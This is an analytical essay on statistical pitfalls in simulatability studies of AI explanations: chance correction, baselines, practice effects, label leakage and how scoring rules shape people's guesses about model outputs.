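A binomial test can reject the hypothesis that everyone guessed even if few people knew the answer. With 930 participants, about 55% correct is enough to pass even the corrected test. Slack and colleagues describe their result for the original inputs, 60% correct, as strong support for the simulatability of neural networks, but it is close to the 50% expected from guessing.

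A chance correction gives a better idea of the size of the effect. Suppose a share s of participants know the answer and the rest guess evenly among K options. The proportion of correct answers, p, is then

p = s + (1 − s)/K

and solving for s gives

s = (p − 1/K) / (1 − 1/K)

For the neural network's original inputs, p is 0.598 and K is 2, so s = (0.598 − 0.5)/0.5 = 0.196. For both questions together, K is 4, because two yes-or-no answers make four combinations. For the decision tree this gives s = (0.639 − 0.25)/0.75 = 0.518. The full set of corrected scores is:

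| Model | Original input | Changed input | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 54% | 55% | 52% |
| Logistic regression | 27% | 25% | 28% |
| Neural network | 20% | 7% | 15% |

For regression, raw accuracy falls from 64% on the original inputs to 46% when both answers must be right, but the drop disappears after the correction. The counts are about what we would see if a little over a quarter of participants could answer both questions and everyone else guessed, with a 50% chance of being right on each. The tree results fit the same pattern, with a little over half of participants able to answer both.

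The neural network results don't fit it. If 15% of people knew both answers, at least 15% must have known the answer for the changed input, but the corrected score there is only 7%. The reason may be that people who got the original input wrong did worse than guessing on the changed input, where only 162 of the 374 (43%) were right. The page for the changed input displayed people's own earlier calculations, so someone who had made a systematic mistake, such as dropping a minus sign, could easily repeat it. The formula assumes that people who don't know the answer guess at random. If they are consistently wrong instead, the corrected score will be too low and can be negative.

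### Which wrong answers are on offer

The formula also assumes that a guesser is equally likely to choose each option. *Keeping Parts Honest* includes a photograph of a common tern that the model classifies as an elegant tern. Suppose a participant has to predict that class from four options. If the other three are a pelican, an owl and a hummingbird, the participant can find the answer from the photograph alone. If the other three are also terns, the participant needs to know something about the model or a lot about terns.

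When the options are two terns and two absurd answers, someone who knows nothing about the model can guess between the terns and score 50%. The formula with K = 4 converts this score to 33% apparent knowledge. K should be the number of options that an uninformed person would seriously consider, which the experimenter usually can't know without testing people who have seen no explanation. Adding options therefore lowers a random guesser's score but doesn't necessarily make the task harder for anyone else.

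For each question in the human study in *Keeping Parts Honest*, the 33 participants saw a photograph of a bird and four panels of evidence, each for a different possible species. After being warned that the model could be wrong, they picked the panel they thought belonged to the bird's true species. The researchers scored each choice twice, against the true species and against the species the model had chosen. They tested four systems, including their own, IsoPartFormer, which matches parts of the bird to parts of an example image and gives each part's share of the decision. Each participant answered three questions per system, which gave 99 answers for each.

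| System | Chose the true species | Chose the model's species |
|---|---|---|
| IsoPartFormer | 43% | 52% |
| ProtoViT | 39% | 46% |
| Grad-CAM | 40% | 38% |
| PDiscoFormer | 25% | 33% |

The two scores can differ only when the model is wrong. The published percentages imply that IsoPartFormer was right on 49 of 99 trials and wrong on 50. On those 50, participants chose the model's wrong species 23 times, the true species 15 times and one of the other two 12 times. With Grad-CAM, which shows a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the decision, participants chose the model's wrong species 14 times out of 50 and the true species 16 times. IsoPartFormer's explanations apparently drew people towards the model's mistakes, which raises the simulation score but would mislead someone trying to identify the bird in the photograph.

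The 52% is hard to interpret as a measure of people's ability to predict the model, because nobody asked them to predict it. An expert who recognised every bird and answered the question as asked would have matched IsoPartFormer on only 49 of the 99 trials, slightly fewer than the participants did. To measure simulation, the experimenter has to ask participants which species the model chose. Hong and Roth did this kind of thing by instructing participants to predict the "robot's" answer.

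The ranking of the systems is also uncertain. The paper reports no significance test for how often people matched the model. Even if the 99 answers per system were all independent, the true gap between two systems would have to be about 20 percentage points for a study to have an 80% chance of detecting it. The observed gap between IsoPartFormer and ProtoViT is five points. Small samples are a particular problem for accuracy because each answer is only right or wrong. Similarly, a "yes" on one of Slack and colleagues' worksheets doesn't show whether the total was just above the 0.5 cut-off or far above it.

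### Following the steps and seeing the reason

Even a perfect score on a worksheet may show only that people can follow instructions. *No silver bullet*, a paper arguing that supposedly interpretable models still need explanations, has an example that makes the problem concrete. A model takes five features, x₁ to x₅, each of which is 0 or 1, and applies the first of these rules that fits:

1. If x₁ and x₂ are both 0, output 0.
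2. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₃ is 0, output 1.
3. If all five features are 1, output 1.
4. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₄ is 0, output 1.
5. If x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and x₅ is 0, output 1.
6. Otherwise, output 0.

Given an input of five 1s, a reader can skip the first two rules, stop at the third and correctly answer 1. The values of x₁ and x₂ are enough to determine this answer, because whenever both are 1, one of rules 2 to 5 applies, whatever the other three features are. If asked why the answer is 1, though, the reader will probably say that all five features are 1. A reader who has noticed that x₁ and x₂ are enough gets the same credit under simulation accuracy as one who hasn't.

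Changing the input doesn't necessarily distinguish these two readers. If x₃ changes to 0, the reader who missed the pattern can go through the rules again, stop at the second one and still answer 1, while the reader who noticed it can answer immediately. In this case response time would be better evidence of understanding than accuracy.

Slack and colleagues found that people spent much less time on the changed inputs than on the original ones, for all three models. They took this as a sign that people were reasoning from their first answer instead of repeating the whole calculation. This is plausible for decision trees, where 77% of the second answers were correct. But only 54% were correct for neural networks, so it is at least as likely that many people gave up on those and guessed.

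The researchers answer the broader objection by saying that their tasks set "lower bounds" on interpretability. If people can't work out a model's output for one input, or say what a small change would do to it, nobody should call the model interpretable even in this limited, local sense. If people can do these things, they may or may not understand anything more. This is a good answer to the complaint that calculation is not understanding, because the researchers claim very little on the basis of a high score.

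But it puts more weight on low scores, which are also ambiguous. The worksheets for the regression and the network ended with a formula containing a power of 2.7, which participants could paste into a search engine. The trees were the only model for which accuracy clearly fell as the number of operations rose. Slack and colleagues suspected that some people had not understood the worksheets, and that this may have hidden a similar trend for the other two models. Some participants also took more than 30 minutes to work out one yes-or-no answer for the largest networks, and they were paid a flat amount.

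By the corrected scores, nearly three quarters of participants could not reliably complete the regression worksheet, which had two to five inputs. This probably reflects the worksheet or participants' patience more than logistic regression itself. Requiring participants to pass practice questions first, as Lage and colleagues did, would make a low score easier to attribute to the model, but the results would then describe only people who can do such worksheets well.

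## Measuring only what the explanation adds

People can often predict a model's outputs fairly well without an explanation. Hase and Bansal's participants correctly predicted 71% of a model's outputs on income records before seeing one. If a study had shown them explanations from the start and reported 75%, the explanations would have looked useful, even though they added only four percentage points. Researchers evaluating explanations therefore report the explanation gain, which is the score with the explanation minus the score without it.

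### The two tests, phase by phase

Hase and Bansal's forward test has four phases:

1. Participants study 16 examples, each with the true answer and the model's output.
2. They predict the model's output for 16 or 32 new cases, without looking back at the examples.
3. They study the same 16 examples again, this time with an explanation of each output.
4. They predict the outputs for the same new cases again, still without looking back.

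The gain is the accuracy in phase 4 minus the accuracy in phase 2.

The counterfactual test has only two rounds. In the first, participants see an input, its true answer, the model's output and an edited version of the input, and predict the output for the edited version. In the second, they repeat the task with the same inputs, but also see an explanation of the model's original output. For example, the model gave a positive rating to a review that said a film "pretty much sucks" but has a funny moment or two. The edit replaced "sucks" with "bothers" and changed a few other words. LIME gave positive weights to "funny" and "moment", which the edit kept, so a reader could correctly infer that the rating would stay positive. Among participants with LIME or prototype explanations (similar examples), three of six answers were right in the first round and five of six in the second.

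Explanations helped less with a review of "a bittersweet film" that the model also rated positive. Under Anchor's rule, the word "bittersweet" was enough for a positive rating, but the edit changed that word to "teary", so the rule no longer applied. The model's rating flipped to negative, and only seven of 13 answers were right after people had seen explanations.

### Four controls

Earlier studies had used some of these steps, but Hase and Bansal were the first to combine four controls.

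The study did not show participants explanations of the test cases, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, which would reveal the answer. In the forward test, participants saw explanations of other cases. In the counterfactual test, they saw explanations of the original input, whose output they already knew.

The second control is the first round of each test, which provides a baseline without explanations. The third is that participants had to answer every question. Anchor's rules cover only some inputs, and if people could skip the rest, a very narrow rule would get a very high score.

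Hong and Roth's 2026 study shows how much skipped questions can affect measured accuracy. They required human participants to answer every question but let LLM simulators decline, and counted declining as a wrong answer. In one condition, GPT-3.5 predicted GPT-4's answers with 48% accuracy without GPT-4's reasoning and 81% with it. But it attempted only 57% of the questions without the reasoning, compared with 91% with it. Among the questions it attempted, accuracy rose from 84% to 88%, so most of the 33-point gain came from attempting more questions.

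The last control is a balanced test set, which Hase and Bansal used to stop people from succeeding by naming the true answer. Yeung, Joshi and colleagues (2020), in *Sequential Explanations with Mental Model-Based Policies*, adopted the same control for a network that tells two handwritten Japanese characters apart and is right 85% of the time. Suppose a participant reads Japanese perfectly and knows nothing about the network:

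| | 100 ordinary cases | 100 balanced cases |
|---|---|---|
| Cases the model gets right | 85 | 50 |
| Cases the model gets wrong | 15 | 50 |
| Score for always naming the true answer | 85% | 50% |

A participant who always gives the true answer matches the model's output only when the model is right, so their score equals the model's accuracy on the test cases. Hase and Bansal's models were right about 81% of the time on film reviews and 83% on income records, so the problem would have been nearly as bad in their study if they hadn't balanced the test cases. They included equal numbers of true positives, false positives, true negatives and false negatives, so always giving the true answer scores 50%. In the counterfactual test, they chose the edits so that the output changed half the time. Always answering "positive" or repeating the original output therefore scores 50% too, as in the worksheet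 study by Slack and colleagues.

Balancing the test set lowers the score to 50% only for someone who judges the truth perfectly. Real people make some of the same mistakes as the model. If both misclassify a sarcastic review, a participant who was only trying to judge the review gets credit for predicting the model. This may partly explain why Hase and Bansal's participants scored well above 50% without explanations, and it is a good reason to subtract a baseline even when the test set is balanced.

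Balancing the test set between cases the model gets right and wrong also changes the size of the measured gain. Suppose an explanation improves people's accuracy by 20 points on cases the model gets wrong and doesn't change it on the others. The gain is 10 points on a balanced test set, but 3 points on ordinary cases if the model errs 15% of the time. Someone looking for the model's mistakes may care more about the 10-point figure. Studies could report people's accuracy separately for the model's right and wrong outputs, which would let readers calculate the gain for any mix.

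### What 39 tests found

Hase and Bansal recruited 32 undergraduates who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. They excluded three, and tested ten people a second time with a different dataset and type of explanation. This gave 39 tests and 2,166 responses, divided among ten combinations of dataset and explanation. The five types of explanation were LIME, Anchor, prototypes, "decision boundary" explanations (paths of edits) and a composite of these four.

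The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points, with the margin of a 95% confidence interval. The first two columns of results combine both tests, and the last two combine both datasets.

| Explanation | Film reviews | Income records | Forward test | Counterfactual test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.99 ± 9.58 | **11.25 ± 8.83** | 5.70 ± 9.05 | 5.25 ± 10.59 |
| Anchor | 1.71 ± 9.43 | 5.01 ± 8.58 | 0.86 ± 10.48 | 5.66 ± 7.91 |
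| Prototype | 3.68 ± 9.67 | 1.68 ± 10.07 | −2.64 ± 9.59 | **9.53 ± 8.55** |
| Decision boundary | −1.93 ± 13.25 | 5.27 ± 10.08 | −0.92 ± 11.87 | 2.48 ± 11.62 |
| Composite | 3.80 ± 11.09 | 0.33 ± 10.30 | −2.07 ± 8.51 | 7.36 ± 9.38 |

Only the two results in bold are distinguishable from zero. Hase and Bansal conclude that LIME improves both forward and counterfactual simulation on income records, but the published result is for the two tests together, so it doesn't establish a gain in each.

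Hase and Bansal calculated the intervals with a block bootstrap. An ordinary bootstrap draws responses at random from the data, with replacement, to build a new dataset of the same size. It then recalculates the result, and repeats this many times to see how much the result varies. Answers from the same person or to the same question are not independent, so Hase and Bansal drew whole participants and whole questions at random instead of single responses. This accounts for the chance that another group of students, or another set of reviews, would have given a different result. The mixed-effects model in the apartment experiments accounted only for differences between people.

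The main problem is that each combination of dataset and explanation had only about four tests. If four different people took them, the bootstrap can draw only 35 different groups of four. Intervals from so few people tend to be too narrow, so the true uncertainty is probably larger than the table shows.

Even at face value, the intervals allow only modest conclusions. LIME's gain on income records could be anywhere from about 2 to 20 points. On film reviews, LIME could have lowered people's scores by as much as 9 points or raised them by as much as 11, so the study can't show that it is useless there. The study also can't show that LIME beats the composite on income records, because the difference between them is 10.9 points and its margin of error is about 13.6 if the two estimates are independent. Reducing a margin of error from 9 points to 3 would take about nine times as much data.

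If no explanation had any effect, about one of the 20 results would still have a p-value below the usual 0.05 threshold. Two did, with p-values of 0.014 and 0.032. A Bonferroni correction for only the ten results in each half of the table would raise these to 0.14 and 0.32. Hase and Bansal also advise caution because of the wide intervals. LIME may well help people with income records, but this study is weak evidence that it does.

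### The second attempt

Hase and Bansal write that any improvement in the forward test is "attributable only to the addition of explanations". This is too strong, because by the final phase participants have also studied the 16 examples twice, thought about each test question once, and had more practice at the task. They may also be tired. In the counterfactual test they don't restudy any examples, but they do answer the same questions a second time.

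Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, criticised the design for this reason. In their own experiments, accuracy sometimes changed between sessions even in groups who never saw an explanation. Each participant completed three sessions, each with five training images and seven test images. In the groups without explanations, average accuracy on a leaf-classification task rose from 70.1% to 76.8% and then 78.6%. On pictures of huskies and wolves it went from 55.7% to 66.2% to 62.9%, and on pictures of foxes it was 58.8% in both the first and the last session.

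The 8.5-point rise on leaves is a little smaller than LIME's 11.25-point gain on income records. The comparison is imperfect because Colin and colleagues showed new training images in every session, while Hase and Bansal showed participants the same examples again, which probably helps less.

Hase and Bansal's own results offer a better check, since everybody made two attempts. Accuracy in the forward test fell by an average of 0.1 points across all five explanations, weighted by the number of responses. If the second attempt alone raised accuracy by several points, the explanations must have lowered it by about as much. It is simpler to suppose that neither had much effect on average.

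In the counterfactual test, accuracy rose with all five explanations, by an average of 6.1 points. A practice effect of about six points would produce this pattern, as would five explanations that all help a little. Accuracy rose by 9.5 points with prototypes and by an average of 5.4 with the other four. This study is far too small to detect a difference of four points, so there is little reason to think prototypes help more than the others.

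Practice explains LIME's result on income records less well. The other four explanations produced an average gain of 2.9 points on these records, and their participants had just as much practice. LIME's lead of 8.3 points is still uncertain, but practice alone should not have produced it.

Regression to the mean could also explain the gains, since a group that does badly in the first round through bad luck will usually do better in the second. Hase and Bansal checked for this and found that the groups with the largest gains had started above the overall average or, in one case, about one point below it. This makes bad luck an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't rule out practice.

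The remedy is a group that goes through both rounds without ever seeing an explanation. The gain is then

(after − before, with explanations) − (after − before, without explanations)

If accuracy rises from 62% to 72% with explanations and from 62% to 68% without them, the gain is 4 points rather than 10.

Later studies have not always included such a group. Yeung and colleagues showed people the same twelve images in a baseline round and five more rounds, with a new explanation before each of the five. They never revealed the correct answers, so participants could not memorise them. But they compared carefully chosen explanations only with randomly chosen ones, so their study can show whether the choice of explanation matters, but not how much of the overall improvement came from practice.

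Hong and Roth also asked their 28 participants for predictions, first without explanations and then with them. Accuracy went from 61.4% to 63.4%, which is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. Average confidence rose much more, from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. The gain in accuracy is so small that a slight practice effect could account for all of it.

### Separate groups

A simpler solution is to give each participant only one condition and compare people who had explanations with people who did not. Both groups get the same practice, so it cancels out. The disadvantage is that differences between people no longer cancel. If each person's score has variance σ² and two scores from the same person have correlation ρ, then the variance of the estimated gain is

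2σ²(1 − ρ)/n for n people tested twice, and 2σ²/m for two groups of m people each.

If the correlation between each person's two scores is 0.5, separate groups need four times as many people in total for the same precision. This is probably why small studies prefer to test everyone twice.

Arora, Pruthi and colleagues (2021), in *Explain, Edit, and Understand*, asked 173 people, in separate groups of about 25, to predict whether a model would classify a hotel review as genuine or fake. People can tell genuine reviews from fake ones only about 60% of the time, so prior knowledge was little help. In training, participants could also edit each review and see how the model's output changed. Hase and Bansal's participants had found it hard to remember what they had learned, so Arora and colleagues put one test review after every two training reviews.

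None of the explanations clearly improved simulation accuracy. For the language model BERT, the estimated effect of LIME was zero, with an interval from −5.5 to 5.4 points. The largest estimated gain was 3.4 points (−2.0 to 8.8), for word weights from a simpler model trained to imitate BERT. A gain is harder to detect because the scores average all of a participant's guesses, including the first ones, which were made before seeing any explanations.

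However, some explanations did help people edit a review to make the model less confident, a task that resembles the original 2017 version of counterfactual simulation. Participants who had seen a list of the imitation model's most important words lowered BERT's confidence by 14.3 points more than the control group did, even though they could no longer see the list. They had evidently learned something about the model that did not improve their predictions.

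For each of three image tasks, Colin and colleagues used eight separate groups of about 30 people. Six groups saw heat maps of the model's decisions, each made by a different method. Another group saw no explanations. The last saw a "control" heat map that marks eye-catching areas of the picture and does not depend on the model. This control is useful because people may pay more attention when they have something extra to look at, and any resulting improvement would look like a benefit of the explanations if the only comparison were with the group that saw none.

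Three of the six methods clearly helped with huskies and wolves, where the model relied on the background, and three helped with leaves. None helped with foxes. On huskies and wolves, the group shown the control map scored an average of 3 points lower than the group without explanations, about one standard error, and on leaves it scored slightly higher. Colin and colleagues concluded from the control map's low scores that a wrong explanation is worse than none, but these differences are weak evidence for that.

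### Differences, ratios and shares

Colin and colleagues describe their score, Utility-K, as the "relative accuracy improvement" from explanations. The formula is a ratio:

Utility-K = (accuracy after K training examples with explanations) / (accuracy after the same K examples without)

A score of 1 therefore means no gain, and 1.2 means accuracy was 20% higher, not 20 percentage points higher. The overall score is defined as the area under the curve of these ratios, though the published values match a plain average over the three sessions.

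Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, divide the gain by the room for improvement instead:

normalised gain = (accuracy with − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

The choice of formula can change which explanation looks better. Here are two of the results from Colin and colleagues, averaged over the three sessions:

| Heat map and task | Without | With | Difference | Ratio | Share of possible gain |
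|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad, huskies and wolves | 61.6% | 74.0% | 12.4 points | 1.20 | 32% |
| Saliency, leaves | 75.2% | 84.8% | 9.6 points | 1.13 | 39% |

SmoothGrad has a larger difference and ratio, but Saliency has a larger normalised gain because it closed more of the gap to perfect prediction. The ratio favours tasks with a low baseline. If people score 50% without explanations, the ratio can reach 2, but if they score 80%, it can't exceed 1.25. The normalised gain favours high baselines and becomes unstable near 100%, where a few answers can change it greatly. It also assumes that perfect prediction is possible. Mayne and colleagues estimated that even a perfect predictor could reach a normalised gain of only 78% for the language model Qwen3-32B, because that model sometimes gives different answers to the same question. The plain difference is easiest to interpret, and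 if a study also reports the baseline, readers can calculate the other two.

Mayne and colleagues found more encouraging results than the studies of 2020 and 2021. They used LLM simulators to predict the behaviour of 18 language models on 7,000 pairs of questions about topics such as health and income. The models' own explanations improved the simulators' accuracy by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, or 11% to 37% of the possible gain. The largest gain was for Gemma 3 4B, where accuracy rose from 70.4% to 81.2%. Explanations from Gemini 3 Flash added less, but it was easier to predict both without them (74.6%) and with them (82.4%). On these figures, someone who has to anticipate a model's behaviour would prefer Gemini 3 Flash.

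The gain also depends on how well the simulator predicts without explanations. The strongest simulator scored 79.4% without them and gained 4.8 points, while the weakest scored 65.0% and gained 11.9. The information included in the baseline also affects the gain. Normally the simulator is given the model's answer to the original question in both conditions. Mayne and colleagues also tried a baseline without that answer, and compared it with a condition that included both the answer and the explanation. Among the Qwen models, the smallest had the lowest gain over the usual baseline and the highest over this one. It gave nearly the same answer to everything, so a single answer was already very informative.

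A low gain can result from making a model more predictable. *Self-CTRL* (2026) describes training a language model to behave consistently with its explanations. This training raised the accuracy of predictions made without the explanations from 73.0% to 78.5%, so the explanations had less room to improve accuracy. Subtracting the baseline is right for judging an explanation, but a study of how predictable a model is should also report the raw score.

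### Explanations that give away the answer

Colin and colleagues hid the explanations during the test, so people could not read the answer off them. But many studies measure how well people predict while they can see the explanation. In those studies, a written rationale that ends "so the answer is exhaustion" makes the output easy to predict, even if it reveals nothing about how the model reached that answer. This problem is called label leakage. Subtracting the baseline does not remove it, because only the condition with the explanation contains the leak.

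Hase, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Leakage-Adjusted Simulatability*, proposed a correction. For each case, a simulator makes three predictions: from the input alone, from the explanation alone, and from both. If the explanation alone is enough to predict the output, the case counts as leaking. The adjusted score is

LAS = ½ (G₁ + G₀)

where G₁ is the explanation gain among leaking cases and G₀ is the gain among the others. Each group gets half the weight, however many cases it contains.

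Suppose 90 of 100 explanations leak and the results are as follows:

| | 90 leaking cases | 10 other cases | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct from the input alone | 54 (60%) | 6 (60%) | 60% |
| Correct with the explanation | 90 (100%) | 2 (20%) | 92% |
| Gain | +40 points | −40 points | +32 points |

The raw gain is 32 points, but LAS is ½(40 − 40) = 0. The explanations that don't give away the answer mislead the simulator, although the raw gain makes the full set look very helpful.

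Hase and colleagues found something similar with a system that answered common-sense questions and then justified its answers. The simulator predicted 92.3% of the outputs when given the system's explanations and 90.1% when given explanations written by people. But the system's LAS was −1.3 ± 4.0, while the human explanations scored 14.7 ± 3.8. About 86% of the system's explanations leaked. When the researchers retrained everything from two other random starting points, the system scored 0.3 and 6.3, so its exact score is unreliable, but the human explanations scored much higher each time.

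LAS still counts the gain from leaking cases, although its name might suggest otherwise. In the example, the score is zero only because the other ten explanations lowered accuracy. If those ten had been blank and left accuracy at 60%, LAS would have been ½(40 + 0) = 20 points, even though the explanations would have helped only by stating the answer. Hase and colleagues kept leaking cases because good explanations often make the conclusion obvious. By their estimate, about 85% of the human explanations for the common-sense questions leaked, as did about 97% of those for a second task, judging whether one sentence follows from another.

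With so much leakage, half the score depends on very few cases. *Logical Satisfiability of Counterfactuals for Faithful Explanations in NLI* (2022) raises the related objection that frequent leakage may overwhelm the averaging. In one set of results for the sentence task, the same type of system had a LAS of 2.7 with a margin of 8.6, even though the simulator predicted 99.9% of its outputs correctly.

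The method also requires many responses when people make the predictions. Someone who has seen the explanation can't then make a fair prediction without it, so each case needs three people. When three of the researchers acted as the simulator, 600 cases took 1,800 responses. Most studies that use the score therefore rely on LLM simulators, which have leakage problems of their own. Publishing G₁ and G₀ separately would be more informative, whether people or LLMs make the predictions. Readers could then see whether the explanations helped when they did not give away the answer, and how few cases that result is based on.

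## What changes when an error becomes a right or wrong answer

Researchers can score a numerical guess by its distance from the model's output, or they can count it as correct if it falls within a set margin of that output, called a tolerance band. Even on the same data, the two methods sometimes rank explanations differently, and they reward different guesses.

### Two scores in one study

Bo and colleagues used both methods in their study of King County house prices. They analysed the absolute error of each guess, but paid a bonus of £0.03 for each guess within 10% of the random forest's price. For a house at the average price, that meant within about $59,000. A guess that was off by $60,000 therefore earned no bonus, just like one that was off by $600,000, although the analysis counted the second error as ten times as large.

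The paper doesn't report how many guesses fell inside the band, but the bonus payments allow a rough estimate. The paper says the bonus rewarded guesses made without the explanation in view. Thirty such guesses would have earned at most £0.90, but the paper gives the maximum as £2.70, which fits 90 guesses, or three for each house. Participants could earn up to £0.45 more for recalling the weights, and the median total bonus was £1.20. If the bonus covered all 90 guesses, someone who received the median made between 25 and 40 of them within 10%, and someone who received the highest bonus, £2.88, made at least 81. These figures combine guesses made with and without the explanation, and they aren't enough to determine whether the band would have ranked the four versions of the explanation in the same order as the mean error did.

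Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues scored predictions only by their distance from the model's price, but their apartment study was still somewhat like a multiple-choice test. They rounded the model's prices to the nearest $100,000, and the answer scale had a label every $100,000 from $0.1m to $2.9m. They don't say whether the slider stopped only at multiples of $100,000. If it did, each question had 31 possible answers, including the two ends of the scale, and the researchers scored the 30 wrong ones by how far off they were. If the slider moved freely, even a participant who did the two-feature arithmetic perfectly would have missed the rounded prices by about $27,000 on average.

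The published averages aren't enough to work out how many of these guesses would fall within a tolerance band. Suppose the slider stopped only at round values, and a guess counts as correct if it is at most $100,000 off. The group that saw the two-feature weights had a mean error of $132,000. That mean is possible with only 34% of guesses correct, if those were exact and all the others were $200,000 off. It is also possible with almost 99% correct, if nearly every guess was $100,000 off and a few were at the wrong end of the slider. Anyone could calculate the real percentage from the data Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues published.

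### How a ranking can reverse

Suppose two groups of five people guess the price a model will predict. In Group A, four people miss by $20,000 and one misses by $520,000. In Group B, all five miss by $60,000.

| Score | Group A | Group B | Better group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean error | 120 | 60 | B |
| Median error | 20 | 60 | A |
| Correct with a band of 50 | 80% | 0% | A |
| Correct with a band of 100 | 80% | 100% | B |

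People in Group A usually get closer to the model's price, but one of them misses by 520. Whether that is better than missing by 60 every time depends on how much harm the large miss does. A researcher who chooses a score also decides how much a large miss counts, perhaps without noticing.

The two bands give different results because all of Group B's errors lie between 50 and 100. Someone who looked at the data first could choose the width that favours their explanation and report a difference of 80 percentage points. Researchers should therefore fix the width in advance and justify it.

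A better option is to report the share of correct guesses at every width. The mean error is then already in the results, because

mean error = ∫₀^∞ M(t) dt

where M(t) is the share of guesses that miss by more than t. In Group A, everyone misses by more than t until t reaches 20, which contributes 20 to the total. From there until t reaches 520, one person in five misses, which contributes 0.2 × 500 = 100. The total is 120, the mean error in the table. In Group B everyone misses until t reaches 60 and nobody does after that, so the total is 60.

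The formula also shows when a ranking can't reverse. If one group has at least as many correct guesses as the other at every width, neither its mean nor its median error can be higher. The ranking can reverse only if the two groups' curves cross. A study can let readers check this by publishing both curves in one extra figure.

### The best guess depends on the score

So far only the scoring rule has changed, while the guesses have stayed the same. But participants may also guess differently depending on which scoring rule they know or assume is being used.

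Consider someone who thinks there is a 40% chance that the model's price is $500,000, a 30% chance that it is $900,000 and a 30% chance that it is $1m. Here is how four possible guesses would do on average, with errors in thousands of dollars:

| Guess | Correct with a band of 25 | Correct with a band of 50 | Mean absolute error | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $500,000 | **40%** | 40% | 270 | 123,000 |
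| $770,000 | 0% | 0% | 216 | **50,100** |
| $900,000 | 30% | 30% | **190** | 67,000 |
| $950,000 | 0% | **60%** | 210 | 82,500 |

The best answer is different for each score. With a narrow band, it is the most likely price (the mode). With a band of $50,000, it is $950,000, which is close enough to two of the three prices to count as correct for either.

Absolute error rewards the median of a person's beliefs. Raising a guess by a dollar reduces the error by a dollar if the model's price is higher, and adds a dollar if it is lower. It is therefore worth going up until the price is equally likely to be on either side, or until the next step would make a lower price more likely than a higher one. In the example this happens at $900,000. Squared error punishes large misses more, and it rewards the mean:

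0.4 × 500 + 0.3 × 900 + 0.3 × 1,000 = 770

This person is certain that the model's price isn't $770,000, but guessing it avoids the largest misses.

Two participants who share these beliefs know the same amount, even if one answers $500,000 and the other answers $900,000. Yet the first participant's expected simulation error is $270,000, and the second's is $190,000. If one group of participants aimed for the most likely price and another for the median, the difference in their errors could be mistaken for a difference in understanding.

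With a percentage band, an uncertain participant can also improve their chance of a bonus by guessing high, because the range of prices that count as correct widens as the guess rises. A guess g is within 10% of the model's price if that price lies between g/1.1 and g/0.9. This range is about $101,000 wide for a guess of $500,000 and about $202,000 wide for a guess of $1m. Suppose a participant believes the model's price is equally likely to be anywhere from $400,000 to $1m. Guessing the median, $700,000, gives a 24% chance of being within 10% and an expected error of $150,000. Guessing $900,000 raises the chance to 30% and the expected error to $217,000.

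A participant who tried to earn as much as possible under Bo and colleagues' rules would therefore have looked worse in the analysis. Few participants probably worked this out for three pence a guess, and everyone faced the same rule, so this incentive is unlikely to explain the large differences between the explanations. Still, Bo and colleagues could easily have avoided the problem by paying for small errors, as they did when they asked participants to recall the weights.

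### Do people try to be exactly right?

In most simulation studies, participants aren't told how their guesses will be scored, so their answers depend partly on what they think a good guess is. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People's Preferences for Predictions*, concluded from 16 studies that people care more about being right than about keeping their average error small.

In one study, 250 people saw how many spotted petals each of 35 flowers had, then predicted the number for the next flower. The mean was 3.2, the median was 4 and the most common number was 5. About 68% of participants answered within half a petal of 5. In another study, participants predicted when a flight would leave. The most common departure time was 6:10, the median was 6:13 and a few long delays pulled the mean to about 6:18. Of these participants, 41% answered within half a minute of 6:10, and far fewer chose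 the median or the mean.

Confusion doesn't seem to explain why people predict the mode. In a study of product ratings, 68% of people who got three questions about numbers right predicted the most common rating, compared with 54% of those who got only one right. Dietvorst also asked people to choose among models that predicted the mode, the median and the mean of the flower data. 61% chose the mode, 26% the median and 13% the mean, so participants preferred the mode even when somebody else had done the calculations.

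Dietvorst deliberately paid nothing for accuracy in the studies where people made their own predictions. Paying people according to how close they came might have pushed their answers towards the median, and a prize for perfect answers might have pushed them towards the mode. A simulation study, by contrast, is meant to measure what people know about a model, so the researchers should want everyone to aim at the same target.

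Dietvorst suggests that people become less sensitive to each extra unit of error as the error grows. When participants imagined predicting the number of petals on a flower, being off by one lowered their happiness by 2.30 points on a nine-point scale, and each further petal of error lowered it by at most 0.95 points. For the roll of a die, the first unit of error lowered happiness by 5.25 points and each later unit by at most 0.20, perhaps because people think of a bet on a die as either won or lost.

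One way to express this is a penalty of e^α, where e is the error and α is between 0 and 1. Dietvorst uses this formula only as an illustration, but it shows how strong the preference for exact answers has to be. In the house-price example, $500,000 is the best guess only when α is below about 0.24. Someone with that α would think missing by $500,000 was less than one and a half times as bad as missing by $100,000. In the flower study, α had to be similarly low, about 0.22, for 5 to be the best answer. It is hard to believe that 68% of people hold such an extreme view of large errors. Many of them may have assumed that the question asked for the most likely number, a possibility Dietvorst also raises.

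In one of the studies in which people chose between models, one model was exactly right on six of nine trials and missed by 3, 7 and 11 on the others. Its rival had smaller squared errors but was never exactly right. Participants earned more, on average, if they picked the rival, because the bonus depended on squared error, yet 87% chose the model that was often right. That model also had the lower mean absolute error (2.3 against 3.2), so the result shows that people don't judge models by squared error, but not that they prefer exact answers to small absolute errors.

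A later study better separates numerical error from answer accuracy. Participants could rely on their own predictions or on a model whose average error was one. 36% used the model when it was always off by exactly one, compared with 51% when it was right half the time and off by two the other half.

But few people care only about exact answers. In another study, participants chose between two models. One was exactly right on two trials out of ten, off by four on four trials and off by eight on the other four. The other model was always off by one, and 92% of participants chose it. So these results don't justify scoring simulation by exact matches, both because most people do mind large errors and because what people like in a prediction is a separate question from what they know about a model.

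Dietvorst's results suggest that some participants in simulation studies report the most likely price, which isn't what absolute error rewards. The apartment study may have encouraged this. After each guess, it asked people how confident they were that the model would "predict this", which sounds like a question about an exact match. The result may not carry over to simulation studies, because Dietvorst's participants usually predicted one event from a distribution they could see, while people in simulation studies predict ten or more outputs in a row and have to form their own idea of what is likely. Dietvorst notes that preferences may change when people make many predictions. The easiest solution is to tell participants how the researchers will score their guesses, and to use the same rule for the bonus and the analysis.

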